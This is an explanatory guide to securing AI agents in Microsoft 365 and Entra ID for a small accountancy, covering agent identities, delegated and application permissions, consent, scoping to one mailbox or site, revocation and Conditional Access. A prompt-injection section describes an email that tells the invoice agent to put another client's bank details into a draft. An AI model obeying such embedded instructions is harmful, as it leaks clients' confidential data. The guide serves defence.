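# Security controls for AI agents in Microsoft 365, cloud platforms and identity systems used by small businesses

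## How a business platform decides what an AI agent may do

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out. In an office, that might mean reading a mailbox, opening a spreadsheet or sending a reply. Chatbots that only produce text are not agents by this definition. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) also distinguishes agents by their ability to take action. It is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard. Microsoft similarly defines an agent as an application that pursues a goal by taking in its surroundings, making decisions and acting on them with the tools it has.

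For a small business, most of those tools are services the staff already use. Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace hold the firm's mail, files and calendars, and an agent usually reaches them through the same identity system that employees sign in with. What the agent can access therefore depends on the account it uses and the permissions someone has given that account, however capable the model is.

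Older business software also worked under permissions, but its developers decided in advance how it would use them. An agent has more freedom in how it uses its permissions. South points out that a button click or a completed form clearly records what the user wanted, whereas an agent may have to work out its task from a forwarded email thread, or from a scanned invoice and a voice command.

Such agents are now common. Microsoft (2026) reports that by 17 November 2026 organisations had registered more than 50 million of them in Agent 365, its paid product for listing, governing and securing agents, which launched in May. The count is not limited to small firms, and some registered agents may not be in regular use.

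### The agents a small firm meets

Microsoft groups its agent products by how much development they require, from ready-made through low-code to fully programmed. It is more useful for a small firm to know how an agent entered its systems, because that largely determines which controls apply.

Some agents come with the office suite, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and the simple agents that staff can make in its Agent Builder. As of June 2026, Agent Builder agents had no separate identity in the firm's directory, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*.

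Copilot Studio is a low-code tool that lets employees who cannot program build agents and connect them to company data. Each new agent gets its own account, and KBY Technologies reported on 30 November 2026 in *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* that customers cannot opt out. Microsoft began automatically moving older Copilot Studio agents to the new account type in September, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a web page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

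An employee can also connect an outside service, such as a meeting-notes product or an invoice processor, to a work account. The employee signs in, sees a list of requested permissions and accepts. Microsoft explains that this one acceptance can add the vendor's agent to the firm's directory, where the vendor's software creates an identity for the agent.

Desktop and browser agents instead operate the screen as a person would, clicking through windows in which an employee has already signed in. South warns that these agents bypass the authorisation controls built around APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. The mail service, for example, cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

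### A 20-person accountancy

A hypothetical accounting firm with 20 staff can represent the typical small business. It has a low-cost Microsoft 365 plan and no security staff. An outside IT provider holds the administrator account and hears from the firm mostly when something breaks.

The accountancy wants an agent for one task, drafting replies to clients who write to a shared mailbox with questions about their invoices. The agent should read those messages, look up the relevant documents in one site on SharePoint, the part of Microsoft 365 that stores shared files, and save a draft for a member of staff to check and send. It needs only access to that mailbox and site, and permission to save drafts. Security specialists use the term "least privilege" for giving an account only the permissions its task requires.

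### One request, step by step

The accountancy's accounts, data and settings are stored in its tenant, its own area within Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft Entra ID is the identity provider, which signs in people and software and issues their access tokens. An access token is a short-lived digital pass that lets its holder call one service with stated permissions.

Suppose the office manager opens the agent in a chat window and asks it to deal with the morning's invoice queries. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* and overview of permissions together describe the following sequence.

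1. **Sign-in.** The manager signs in to the agent's application with her work account. Entra ID confirms who she is and issues a token for that application.
2. **Consent.** The agent needs permission to read mail. Entra ID looks for an earlier grant. With an ordinary application, if it finds none, it shows a prompt naming the publisher and the permissions requested, and the manager or an administrator accepts or refuses.
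3. **Token.** The agent cannot hand the manager's first token to the mail service, because each token has exactly one audience, the service it is meant for. The agent exchanges it at Entra ID for a new one. Entra ID applies the firm's Conditional Access rules at this point and may refuse.
4. **Call.** The agent sends its request to the mail service with the new token attached.
5. **Check.** The mail service validates the token, reads the permissions in it and returns the messages or an error.

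To open the SharePoint site the agent needs another token, with SharePoint as its audience.

Access tokens expire, but that seldom interrupts the agent. A sample token in Microsoft's documentation, for an agent acting alone, lasts about eight hours. An application acting for a user may also hold a refresh token, which Microsoft describes as long-lived, and use it to get new access tokens as the old ones expire. Entra ID checks the Conditional Access rules again at each new token request, typically when a token expires or after a critical event. Between requests, the agent generally keeps using its current token.

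These controls protect only services that rely on Entra ID. If an agent reaches a service with an API key (a fixed secret that works like a password for software), it does not request a token from Entra ID, so Conditional Access does not apply.

### Where the permissions sit

Entra ID uses a service principal to record what a piece of software may do in a given tenant. In Microsoft's example, one company develops a personnel application and two others use it. The developer holds the application's single global definition, and each customer has its own service principal with the permissions its administrator granted. The accountancy can use its service principal to withdraw an outside agent's access in its own tenant, but it cannot change how the vendor built the product.

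The permissions on that record come in two kinds. A delegated permission lets software act on behalf of a signed-in person, with no more access than that person has. An application permission lets software act in its own name, often across the whole tenant. Microsoft's example is Files.Read.All, which exists in both forms. The delegated form lets an application read the files that the signed-in user can open, while the application form lets it read every file in the tenant.

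The second version would give the accountancy's agent access to payroll, the partners' own papers and every client's tax records, although its job is to answer questions about invoices. Users can consent to many delegated permissions over their own data, but application permissions generally need an administrator's consent. At this firm, the administrator is the outside IT provider, who may know little about what the agent is for.

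### Agent identities, blueprints and sponsors

Many AI agents run on ordinary service principals. Microsoft now also offers a separate account type, the agent identity, and gives two main reasons for it. The first is scale, because an agent may exist for only minutes and an automated system may create and delete thousands in a day. This reason hardly applies to an accountancy with one invoice agent. The second, which applies to firms of any size, is that a firm needs to distinguish an agent's actions from those of a person or an ordinary application. As of September 2026, Microsoft made agent identities available to all Entra customers, but extending Entra's security features to them required Agent 365.

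Microsoft defines an agent identity as a special kind of service principal with an identifier and a display name but no password, certificate or other credential. Its blueprint, the template Entra ID uses to create agent identities, holds the credentials and obtains tokens for those identities. The security firm Compass Security (2026) tried to attach credentials directly to an agent identity and could not.

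This arrangement leaves fewer secrets to protect, but it makes the blueprint's secret more valuable, since one blueprint can obtain tokens for all the agents made from it. Copilot Studio customers avoid this problem because Microsoft owns the blueprint. As of June 2026, nobody in the customer's tenant, including administrators, could generate tokens with such an agent's identity. This is an advantage for a firm without security staff, because it has no blueprint secret to leak.

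Agent identities cannot show a user the consent prompt, according to the tracker's summary of Microsoft's documentation. Someone therefore has to authorise their delegated permissions, normally through the blueprint, before the office manager types a request.

An administrator can also use a blueprint to disable every agent made from it, or to apply one access rule to all of them. Microsoft recommends one blueprint with one agent identity even for a "low-code singleton agent", the pattern closest to the accountancy's, because this gives the firm the same policies, monitoring and audit entries as a larger firm. It concedes that a blueprint might seem redundant for a single agent.

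From November 2026, ordinary users can create agent blueprints unless an administrator turns the setting off (Topedia Blog, *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra*, 2026). A blueprint's local record in a tenant automatically receives permission to create agent identities. As of September 2026, an administrator could disable or remove the record but could not revoke this permission.

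Every new agent identity needs a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it. Microsoft also has a separate, optional role of owner, who handles the technical settings. The sponsor decides whether the business still needs the agent and, after a security incident, may have to say whether its behaviour was expected. Sponsors can disable an agent, but by November 2026 they could no longer turn it back on. Only an owner or an administrator can do that.

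In Copilot Studio, the employee who creates an agent automatically becomes its sponsor, the person on record as answerable for it. An office manager who builds an invoice agent may become its sponsor without noticing. When she leaves the firm, someone else has to take over the role.

### Three ways for an agent to gain access

A token issued to an agent can identify both what Microsoft calls the subject, for whom the operation takes place, and the actor, which carries it out. In Microsoft Entra, the subject depends on how the agent gains access, but the actor is always an agent identity.

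| How the agent gains access | Subject of the token | Actor | What limits its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user | The agent identity | Delegated permissions, and what the user can open |
| Under its own identity | The agent identity | The agent identity | Application permissions and other rights given to the agent identity |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | The agent identity | Delegated permissions, and what that account can open |

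AI agents most commonly work on behalf of a signed-in user. This arrangement is easy to understand and limits the agent to that user's access, but in a small firm one person's access can be very wide. If the office manager can open the payroll folder, an agent with general permission to read her files can open it too.

South's paper argues that agents too often act in ways that can't be distinguished from the user's own actions, so no one can later tell which of them did what. South wants agents to prove that a user delegated a task to them while remaining identifiable themselves. A token that names the manager as subject and the agent identity as actor meets much of that requirement, but a browser agent working inside the manager's signed-in session leaves no such record.

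An agent that runs on a schedule or starts work when a message arrives has no signed-in user to act for. It can instead request a token under its own identity. No user's access then limits the agent, so it can do whatever its own permissions allow.

The remaining option is to give the agent its own user account, with a mailbox and a place in the staff directory. Microsoft calls an agent set up this way a digital worker. An administrator can assign the account a licence and add it to most groups, much as for a new employee. But Microsoft ties the account permanently to one agent identity, allows it no password or passkey and bars it from privileged administrator roles. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security vendor Semperis, decoded a token issued this way and found that it listed the agent's user account as the user and the agent identity as the application, as Microsoft's documentation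 describes.

Deleting the agent identity does not delete the account. As of June 2026, Microsoft advised administrators to remove the leftover account by hand, although the account could no longer sign in.

Microsoft is encouraging businesses to give AI agents their own accounts. In *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, Moore (2026) announced "agent accounts" for Copilot Studio on 15 October. These accounts are meant for agents that belong to the organisation and remain in place when the people who work with them change jobs.

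All three routes are open to the accountancy in principle. Microsoft's guidance is that a single low-code agent needs no user account unless it must use Exchange (the mail service behind Microsoft 365), Teams or another system that requires one. That exception is relevant here because this agent mostly reads a mailbox. The agent can use the office manager's access if it runs only when she asks, but if the partners want drafts waiting at eight in the morning, it needs access that does not depend on her being there.

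### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a document, email or web page that an agent treats as an instruction. An attacker who gets an agent to read such text may be able to direct its actions without stealing a password or breaking into an account.

Microsoft offers network controls intended to detect and block these attacks. The token flow cannot do this because the mail service checks whether the agent has a valid token with the right permission but cannot determine what prompted the request.

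Anyone can email the accountancy's shared mailbox. A message could ask an ordinary question about an invoice, then tell the agent to look up another client's bank details and include them in the draft. If the agent obeys, every step goes through normally because the manager's sign-in is genuine, the consent is on record and the token is valid. The employee who reads the draft before sending it might notice. Otherwise, the damage depends on what the agent could reach, which may be one SharePoint site or every file the firm has.

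## Microsoft 365: permissions and consent

An agent's access to data in Microsoft 365 depends on its account, its permissions and how carefully the firm has shared its files. Software usually gets to mail, files and calendars through Microsoft Graph, a common interface to Microsoft's cloud services. Each Graph permission covers one type of data and one level of access. For example, Mail.Read lets software read messages, and Mail.Send lets it send them.

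### When an agent works for an employee

Microsoft explains that an agent with delegated permissions can access only what both the permissions it was granted and its user's own rights allow. If an accountancy's office manager uses an agent that has permission only to read mail, the agent cannot open her files, even though she can.

This overlap is narrow only if the firm shares its files narrowly. Suppose someone at the accountancy once shared the payroll site with all staff to solve a one-day problem and never undid it. Employees may not know they can open the site, but an agent that searches everything its user can open may find it at once and could quote a salary in reply to a harmless question. This problem, usually called oversharing, existed before the agent, but the agent makes overshared files much easier to stumble on.

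SharePoint's best-known sharing settings control sharing with people outside the organisation. As of 2025 an administrator could allow sharing with anyone who has a link, with new and existing guests, with existing guests only, or with nobody outside the organisation. A site could be stricter than the tenant but not looser. These settings do little to limit an agent that works for an employee, for which sharing inside the firm matters more. The built-in group "Everyone except external users" gives every employee access to whatever someone shares with it, and any agent with file permissions gets the same access when it works for one of them. A link for "people in your organisation" is less risky than it sounds, because an employee gains access only after opening it.

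An agent with its own user account raises the same issue. In preview documentation from April 2026, Microsoft describes adding such an agent to a SharePoint site as a member. If the IT provider puts the account in an all-staff group to save time, the agent can open everything the firm has shared with that group.

Sensitivity labels can protect individual documents. A label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that stays with a file or email, and an administrator can set it to encrypt the content. The encryption settings list what each person may do with the content. As of 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could use the text of an encrypted file only if the user had the right to copy from it as well as view it. The accountancy could therefore let staff view a salary review without the right to copy from it, which would keep Copilot from summarising it.

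Microsoft says its platform checks agents against permissions, labels and policies. An outside agent that downloads an encrypted file would still need the right to decrypt it. But a label without encryption does not itself stop anyone from reading a file, and labels do not protect unlabelled files. They also can't protect the invoices the agent must read for its work.

### When an agent works in its own name

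Microsoft warns that software with the application permission Mail.Read can by default read every mailbox in the organisation. Application permissions for calendars, contacts and mailbox settings apply just as broadly. With Mail.Read, the accountancy's agent that runs at six in the morning can read the partners' correspondence as well as the invoice queries.

Microsoft prefers delegated access to SharePoint where possible and considers application access the higher risk. That makes sense in a large company where each person can open a small part of the files, but it's less clear in a 20-person accountancy, where a partner may be able to open nearly everything. An agent with that partner's delegated access could open the same files, so an agent with application access to only one site would be safer. The firm needs to compare what each agent could open.

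### Who can approve an application

An administrator decides which permissions employees can approve themselves. The firm can turn off user consent completely. According to Microsoft's *Implement and configure consent settings*, it can instead let employees approve only permissions it classifies as low-impact, or any permission that does not require an administrator's approval. The firm can also write its own policy.

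New tenants start with a setting called "Let Microsoft manage your consent settings". Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* explains that employees can then approve any delegated permission normally open to them, except those on a list that Microsoft updates. The list has grown in three stages:

- **July to August 2025.** Microsoft (2025) began requiring an administrator's approval before outside applications could access files and sites.
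- **October to November 2025.** Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) extended this to mail, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings. It also covered older mail protocols such as IMAP and POP.
- **June to July 2026.** Microsoft (2026) added eight permissions for contacts, people and tasks.

The list contained 28 Graph permissions in March 2026, and the latest additions bring it to 36. An older Microsoft page on user consent can mislead administrators because it still describes the earlier default, which let employees give an application access to their own mailboxes.

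The list omits some permissions that would be useful to an attacker. It does not include Mail.Send, even after the 2026 additions, so an employee may still be able to let an outside agent send email as her, though she can't let it read her inbox. The list also includes Files.Read.All but not Files.Read, which covers a user's own files. However, Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites* (2025) described Files.Read as one of the permissions Microsoft was blocking, so an administrator who cares about it should test whether users can still grant it.

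An exception for popular mail programs still lets employees connect Apple Mail, Spark, eM Client, Thunderbird and two Android mail applications. By August 2026, the exception covered all the Graph and Exchange permissions on Microsoft's list, according to the documentation text in Entra Diff's *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026).

The changes also don't affect consent settings that firms had chosen themselves or approvals that employees had already given. An accountancy whose IT provider once allowed employees to approve everything may therefore have gained no protection. A meeting-notes service that an employee connected in 2024 can keep reading that person's calendar until the employee or an administrator removes it. Attackers in the Drift and Vercel breaches exploited access that companies had given to outside applications, so these old approvals are worth reviewing.

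Changing the policy in detail takes some technical skill. In June 2025 Office 365 IT Pros noted that the Entra admin centre had no screen for managing consent policies, so administrators had to use PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, or call Graph directly. If two policies apply to an employee, her request is allowed if either one permits it, even if the other excludes it. For a firm without security staff, turning user consent off or keeping the managed setting is easier to get right than writing a policy.

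### Asking an administrator

When the managed setting blocks an employee, Microsoft's admin consent workflow lets her request approval from the firm's administrators on the sign-in screen. An administrator has to set up the workflow first. Microsoft warned in its 2025 notice that she cannot request approval there without it. The accountancy's staff would see a refusal and would probably ring the IT provider, or give up and use a personal account.

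By default, Microsoft also sends a request to an administrator if it judges the request risky. In April 2026 Microsoft listed two problems with this process. Employees whose requests it had blocked as risky saw no mention of risk, and the workflow did not work properly for permissions requested by agent identities, so users had to contact an administrator directly. The list predates the general release of agent identities, and Microsoft may have fixed both problems since.

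An Application Administrator can approve any permission except application permissions for Microsoft Graph, which include tenant-wide access to mail. In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* gave the AI Administrator role almost the same power, with the same exception. The accountancy could therefore let its IT provider approve everyday requests through one of these roles and keep the more powerful Global Administrator account for rare cases.

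Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, in the edition for its Chinese cloud, cautions that someone who owns a service principal can approve the application permissions that service offers, even without an administrator role. Software that holds a powerful enough permission can sometimes approve permissions as well. A list of administrators therefore doesn't show everyone who can grant access.

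Agent identities cannot show users the consent prompt. Some Microsoft guidance tells developers to send users to one, but according to newer text from August in Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), the attempt returns an error. Agents can instead inherit permissions that an administrator has approved on their blueprint.

An agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows it and someone has approved it on the blueprint's local record in the tenant. Compass Security found that inherited permissions did not appear when it looked up the agent identity itself. An IT provider who checks only that record could wrongly conclude that the agent has no access to mail.

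An administrator can either list the permissions that agents inherit from their blueprint, up to 40 for each service, or let them inherit every permission the blueprint has for that service. With the second option, agents also automatically inherit any permission added to the blueprint later. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list, and a firm with one invoice agent has little reason to do anything else.

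### Limiting an agent to one SharePoint site

Most Graph permissions for files take effect as soon as an administrator approves them. The permission Sites.Selected works differently. It gives an application no access at first, and an administrator then has to name the sites. Microsoft sets out three requirements:

1. An administrator approves Sites.Selected for the application in Entra ID.
2. Someone with sufficient rights assigns the application a role on a particular site.
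3. The application obtains a token that contains the permission.

If any of them is missing, the application gets no access. The available roles are read, write, owner and full control. The accountancy's agent needs only to read the invoice documents, so it should get the read role. With full control, it could also give other applications access to lists and files within the site.

Related permissions narrow the access further, to one list, folder or file. *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) shows in one example that access to a folder includes every file in it. A folder normally inherits its permissions from its site, but assigning an application to the folder breaks that inheritance, leaving the firm with another set of permissions to maintain. Site-level grants don't break inheritance. The accountancy would do better to keep invoices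 in their own site than to manage exceptions folder by folder.

These permissions also exist in delegated form, where SharePoint allows only what both the application and the user are permitted to do. An office manager who can open five sites could therefore use an agent that reaches just one of them. This is probably the best answer to oversharing for a single agent, since it works even if the firm never cleans up its other sites.

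The setup is difficult for a small firm because Microsoft's instructions use a Graph call rather than an ordinary settings page, and assigning an application to a whole site requires Sites.FullControl.All, a very powerful permission. The IT provider should use that permission for the setup and must not leave it with the agent.

### Limiting an agent to one mailbox

For mail, Microsoft has a separate system, which Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes. It applies to software that works in its own name. An administrator uses PowerShell to do the following:

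1. Create a record in Exchange that points to the agent's service principal in Entra ID.
2. Define a scope, which is a rule that selects mailboxes, for instance by a custom label or by membership of a group.
3. Assign the agent a role, such as Application Mail.Read, within that scope.
4. Test the assignment against a mailbox inside the scope and one outside it.

The accountancy's agent needs Application Mail.ReadWrite to save drafts. This role does not include permission to send, so the agent cannot skip the employee check that the firm wants for every reply, even if a malicious email contains instructions to do so. But the role also lets the agent change and delete messages, which is more access than the task requires, because Microsoft's list has no role for creating drafts alone.

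Permissions from Exchange and Entra ID add together, which is easy to overlook. If the IT provider approved Mail.Read for the whole tenant last year and now adds an Exchange role limited to one mailbox, the agent can still read every mailbox. To restrict the agent to that mailbox, the provider also has to remove the older grant.

The test in step 4 does not catch this mistake, because it ignores permissions granted in Entra ID. It could report that a partner's mailbox is outside the agent's scope while the agent is reading it. An IT provider therefore needs to check the agent's permissions in Entra ID separately.

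Some firms may still have an older limit called an application access policy. Unlike the newer roles, it restricts permissions granted in Entra ID. Microsoft now calls it a legacy feature, advises against using it for new setups and plans to announce its retirement.

This system has no equivalent for delegated access. An agent that works for the office manager and needs a shared mailbox would use a permission such as Mail.ReadWrite.Shared, which covers her own mailbox and every shared mailbox she can open.

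### Permissions that agents can't have

Microsoft refuses some permissions to agent identities, even if an administrator wants to approve them. Its preview documentation for Microsoft Graph lists about 60, including permissions to manage users, reset passwords, assign administrator roles and read all Teams chats. The list also includes Files.Read.All and Sites.Read.All, so the restriction partly prevents tenant-wide access to files.

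Microsoft's list of permissions blocked for agents includes none that begin with "Mail", even though the application form of Mail.Read covers every mailbox. This is surprising because Microsoft describes the blocked permissions as ones that go beyond a single user or involve administrative control. Microsoft says agents can have delegated Mail.Read because it stays within one user's data, but that reasoning does not apply to the application form.

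To test the restrictions, Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to an agent identity. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Many of the 944 are presumably harmless, so the number alone doesn't show that the restrictions are weak. But Compass Security classed six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous, and some gave powers similar to those of blocked ones.

Microsoft's restrictions on administrator roles have similar gaps. An agent identity cannot be a Global Administrator or a User Administrator. Microsoft says that only lower-privileged roles are available, but its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator. Microsoft has since begun to allow custom roles, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the tracker of documentation changes. The accountancy's agent needs none of these roles. The restrictions may prevent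 the worst mistakes, but the firm still has to decide what access is sensible for its agent.

### The accountancy's grant, broad and narrow

Suppose the accountancy has 20 employees, each with a mailbox and a OneDrive, plus three shared mailboxes and eight SharePoint sites. The agent must prepare drafts before the office opens, so it works in its own name. The table compares the quickest setup with the most careful one. The quick, broad setup assumes an ordinary service principal because, according to Microsoft's list, an agent identity can't be granted Files.Read.All.

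| | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Mail permission | Mail.ReadWrite, approved in Entra ID | Application Mail.ReadWrite, assigned in Exchange |
| Mailboxes exposed | 23 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| File permission | Files.Read.All, approved in Entra ID | Sites.Selected, with the read role on the invoice site |
| SharePoint sites exposed | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Employees' OneDrives exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
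| Can change or delete mail | In all 23 mailboxes | In the invoice mailbox |
| Can send mail | No | No |
| Work for the administrator | Approve two permissions | Approve one permission, make one Graph call and run several Exchange commands |

The agent works equally well with a broad or a narrow grant, so a broad one can go unnoticed for years. Setting up the narrow grant might take an afternoon for an IT provider who has never done it, and a small firm has to pay for that time.

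The narrow grant keeps payroll, the partners' mail and the clients' tax records out of the agent's reach, provided that nobody has stored copies in the invoice site. But that site holds documents for all the firm's clients, so a malicious email could still cause the agent to put one client's bank details into a draft for another. Preventing that would require a separate agent or grant for each client, or a check outside the permission system.

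If the office manager used the agent herself, its access would depend on hers. If she can open her own mailbox, two shared mailboxes and five sites, an agent with Mail.ReadWrite.Shared and delegated Files.Read.All could reach all of them, along with her OneDrive. Replacing Files.Read.All with delegated Sites.Selected would cut the sites from five to one without changing the agent's mailbox access.

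### Agents built in Copilot Studio

Agents made in Copilot Studio often reach mail and files through connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as Outlook, SharePoint and Dropbox. A firm controls these connectors partly through the Power Platform, Microsoft's family of low-code tools, so checking Entra ID alone is not enough.

The main control is a data policy, in which an administrator sorts connectors into business, non-business and blocked groups. As of 2025, an agent could not combine business and non-business connectors. If the accountancy put Outlook and SharePoint in the business group and blocked every other connector it could, an employee's agent could not use a Dropbox connector to copy client files to a personal account. But data policies mostly apply to whole services. They don't limit an agent to the invoice mailbox, and if the agent can send email through Outlook,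 an attacker may be able to use it to get data out.

The person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, chooses whether users have to sign in. As of 2025 the choices included Microsoft sign-in, a manual setup for other identity providers, and no authentication. With no authentication, anyone who finds the link can talk to the agent. Microsoft warns that an attacker could find such an agent through a public address or a leaked Copilot Studio link, then use the agent's access to company data and connected tools. The firm's records would not show which user made the requests. An administrator could use a data policy to block agents without sign-in, which is safer than relying on each maker to choose correctly.

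Even when users sign in, a connector can run with either the credentials of the person in the chat or those of the agent's maker. Makers may prefer their own so that users don't have to connect anything. Suppose the office manager builds an agent, connects it to SharePoint with her own account and shares it with the whole office. If a trainee asks about pay, the agent can look in the payroll folder because the office manager can open it, even though the trainee cannot.

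An agent that uses its maker's credentials isn't limited by the permissions of the person using it, as delegated access normally is. If the maker has turned sign-in off, strangers can use the maker's access too. An agent that employees chat with is therefore much safer if it connects with each user's own credentials.

Some makers try to restrict what an agent discloses through instructions, such as telling it never to discuss salaries with trainees. Microsoft's *Designing Authorization‑Aware AI Agents* argues against relying on such instructions and describes a design for Copilot Studio in which every action stays within the requesting user's permissions. This is the right approach because a language model may misread an instruction or follow a conflicting one in an email, while SharePoint's permission check does not depend on how the model interprets the request.

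Agents that start automatically are harder to set up this way. When a new email triggers the accountancy's agent, there is no user in a chat with credentials the agent could use. As of 2025, such triggers ran with the maker's credentials. The agent accounts that Moore announced in October 2026 are an alternative that does not depend on one employee, but the firm would still have to decide what the new account can open.

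### Taking access away

Resetting an employee's password when something goes wrong may not stop an agent. An agent that works in its own name does not use any employee's password, and one that works for an employee may hold a refresh token that survives the reset. As of 2025, a password reset cancelled many refresh tokens but not those held by server-based applications, which include many outside agents.

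Revoking an employee's sessions is stronger because it also cancels her refresh tokens for those applications. The consent remains, however, so the agent can start again once she signs back in to the agent. The table lists what each measure does.

| Measure | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the employee's password | Sign-ins with the old password, and some refresh tokens | Consent, refresh tokens held by server-based applications, and agents working in their own name |
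| Revoke the employee's sessions | All refresh tokens issued for her | Consent, agents working in their own name, and often current access tokens until they expire |
| Delete a grant in Entra ID | New tokens with that permission | Other grants, Exchange roles, and probably current tokens until they expire |
| Remove the agent's role on a SharePoint site | Access through that role | Access to other sites, and any broader file permission |
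| Remove the agent's role in Exchange | Access through that role, after up to two hours | Any mail permission granted in Entra ID |
| Disable the service principal or agent identity | All new tokens for it | Its grants, and often current tokens until they expire |
| Delete the service principal | New tokens, its grants and its Exchange roles | Often current tokens until they expire |

An agent may keep its access for some time after an administrator deletes its grant. Microsoft says that an application loses access to SharePoint as soon as its permission is revoked, but the same page says that SharePoint accepts whatever permissions are in the token, so a token issued earlier probably still works for a while. Removing the agent's role on the site should be faster, because SharePoint looks up that role when it calculates access. For mail, Microsoft gives a delay of 30 minutes to two hours,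 with the longer wait for agents in active use.

According to Microsoft, a disabled agent identity keeps its permissions and group memberships. If someone turns it back on, by mistake or on purpose, it can use all of them again without a new approval. A former sponsor who asks the IT provider to switch an old agent back on may not realise how much access it will have.

In an emergency, the accountancy's IT provider should disable the agent first, because that immediately stops it from getting new tokens. The provider should then remove the agent's roles in SharePoint and Exchange, followed by its grants in Entra ID and any permissions it inherits from a blueprint. If the agent also acted on the office manager's behalf, revoking her sessions ends that access. None of these steps cancels a fixed API key the agent holds for another service, so the provider should cancel that key separately.

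Permissions that an administrator grants directly have no expiry date, so a forgotten agent can keep its access for years. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a Microsoft preview policy for agent identities that notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to turn the policy on.

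## Microsoft 365: Conditional Access for agents

Conditional Access determines whether Entra ID issues an access token to an agent. Permissions then limit what the agent can do with that token. An administrator writes each Conditional Access policy as an if-then rule. For example, if an employee wants to open company email, she must first complete multifactor authentication, which means proving who she is with more than a password.

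Entra ID checks policies only when an agent requests a token, so a new policy can take hours to affect an agent that is already running. If the accountancy's invoice agent gets an eight-hour token at six in the morning and the IT provider turns on a policy that blocks it at nine, the agent may keep working until two in the afternoon. Some services are an exception because they support Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation, which can enforce a policy almost immediately after specific events.

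Entra ID applies policies based on the token's subject, so the same agent can fall under different policies depending on how it gains access. The table lists the options as Microsoft documented them in June 2026.

| How the agent gains access | Whom the policy targets | What Entra ID can check | What the policy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user | The user's location, device and risk level | Block, or allow on conditions such as multifactor authentication |
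| Under its own identity | The agent identity or its blueprint | The agent's risk level (preview) | Block |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account (preview) | The agent's risk level and, if it runs on a managed computer, the device and network (preview) | Block, or require an approved device or network |

Microsoft had added the device requirement for agents' user accounts by mid-June 2026, so its May 2026 guide, *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents*, is out of date where it lists blocking as the only control for these accounts too.

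### Agents that work for an employee

When the office manager asks the agent to answer the morning's invoice queries, she is the subject of the token, so the policy has to target her, directly or through a group. A policy that targets the agent identity has no effect on this request.

Entra ID can check a user when they sign in to an agent's application and again when the agent exchanges their token for one that opens mail or SharePoint. If a firm requires multifactor authentication for mail but not for the agent's chat window, the user could sign in with a password and type a request, but the agent would fail to get a mail token until the user completed the extra step. Microsoft recommends a baseline policy that requires multifactor authentication from all users for all resources, with no application exceptions. This would avoid the interruption and protect the user's account whether or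 not they use an agent.

The IT provider sets the policy to cover all users except the firm's emergency account, a spare administrator account kept in case a faulty policy locks everyone else out. The policy should start in report-only mode, in which Entra ID records what the policy would have done without enforcing it.

For an agent working on someone's behalf, Microsoft's location rules use the place where the user signs in, not where the agent runs. If the accountancy allows sign-ins only from its own country, an agent in a data centre abroad passes when the manager signs in from her desk but fails when she signs in from overseas. The rule is useful against a thief who has her password, but it doesn't control where the agent processes client data.

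Multifactor authentication is similarly limited because it shows that the manager was present when she signed in, but not that she approved what the agent did over the following hours.

A firm that has decided against such agents, or needs to pause their use, can stop employees from using them. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a policy that covers all users, targets "All agent resources" and blocks access. Employees then can't sign in to agents, and agents can't act on their behalf. At the accountancy, this would also stop the office manager from using the invoice agent.

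### Blocking every agent except the approved ones

An agent that runs with nobody signed in cannot enter a code or scan a fingerprint. According to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, blocking is therefore the only control available for an agent identity, and the agent's risk level is the only condition. A firm cannot, for instance, allow the agent access only from a certain network.

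It can still choose which agents to block and from which services. The most useful policy for a small firm is probably the one that blocks every agent except those it has approved. Microsoft gave these steps as of 23 November 2026:

1. Sign in to the Entra admin centre with at least the Conditional Access Administrator role and start a new policy.
2. Apply the policy to agents and include all agent identities.
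3. Exclude the approved agents by selecting their identities or blueprints.
4. Select all resources as the target.
5. Choose "Block" as the access control.
6. Set the policy to report-only and create it.
7. Review its effect, then switch it to "On".

The accountancy would exclude only its invoice agent. In report-only mode, the IT provider might discover others, such as an agent that a trainee built in Copilot Studio or a vendor's agent that entered the directory when an employee accepted a consent prompt. The firm then has to decide whether to keep each one. An accountancy should probably leave the policy in report-only mode through at least one month-end, because an agent that runs only at month-end won't appear before then.

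After the provider turns on the policy, any new agent identity starts out blocked. This is useful because ordinary users can now create agent blueprints by default. The policy does not stop them from creating agents, because Entra ID does not apply Conditional Access when a blueprint requests the token it needs to create one. The new agent would exist in the directory but could not get a token in its own name to read mail.

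Despite its broad wording, this policy does not affect agents that work on an employee's behalf, so it leaves out many agents that a small firm is likely to have. A meeting-notes service that reads an employee's calendar with her consent probably works this way, so the consent settings remain the main control over it.

The policy also does not cover agents that have no agent identity. Microsoft says some agents built with earlier versions of its tools run on ordinary service principals and fall under the same policies as any other application. It is moving older Copilot Studio agents to agent identities, but a vendor's product may continue to run without one. Agents that use an API key are not covered either.

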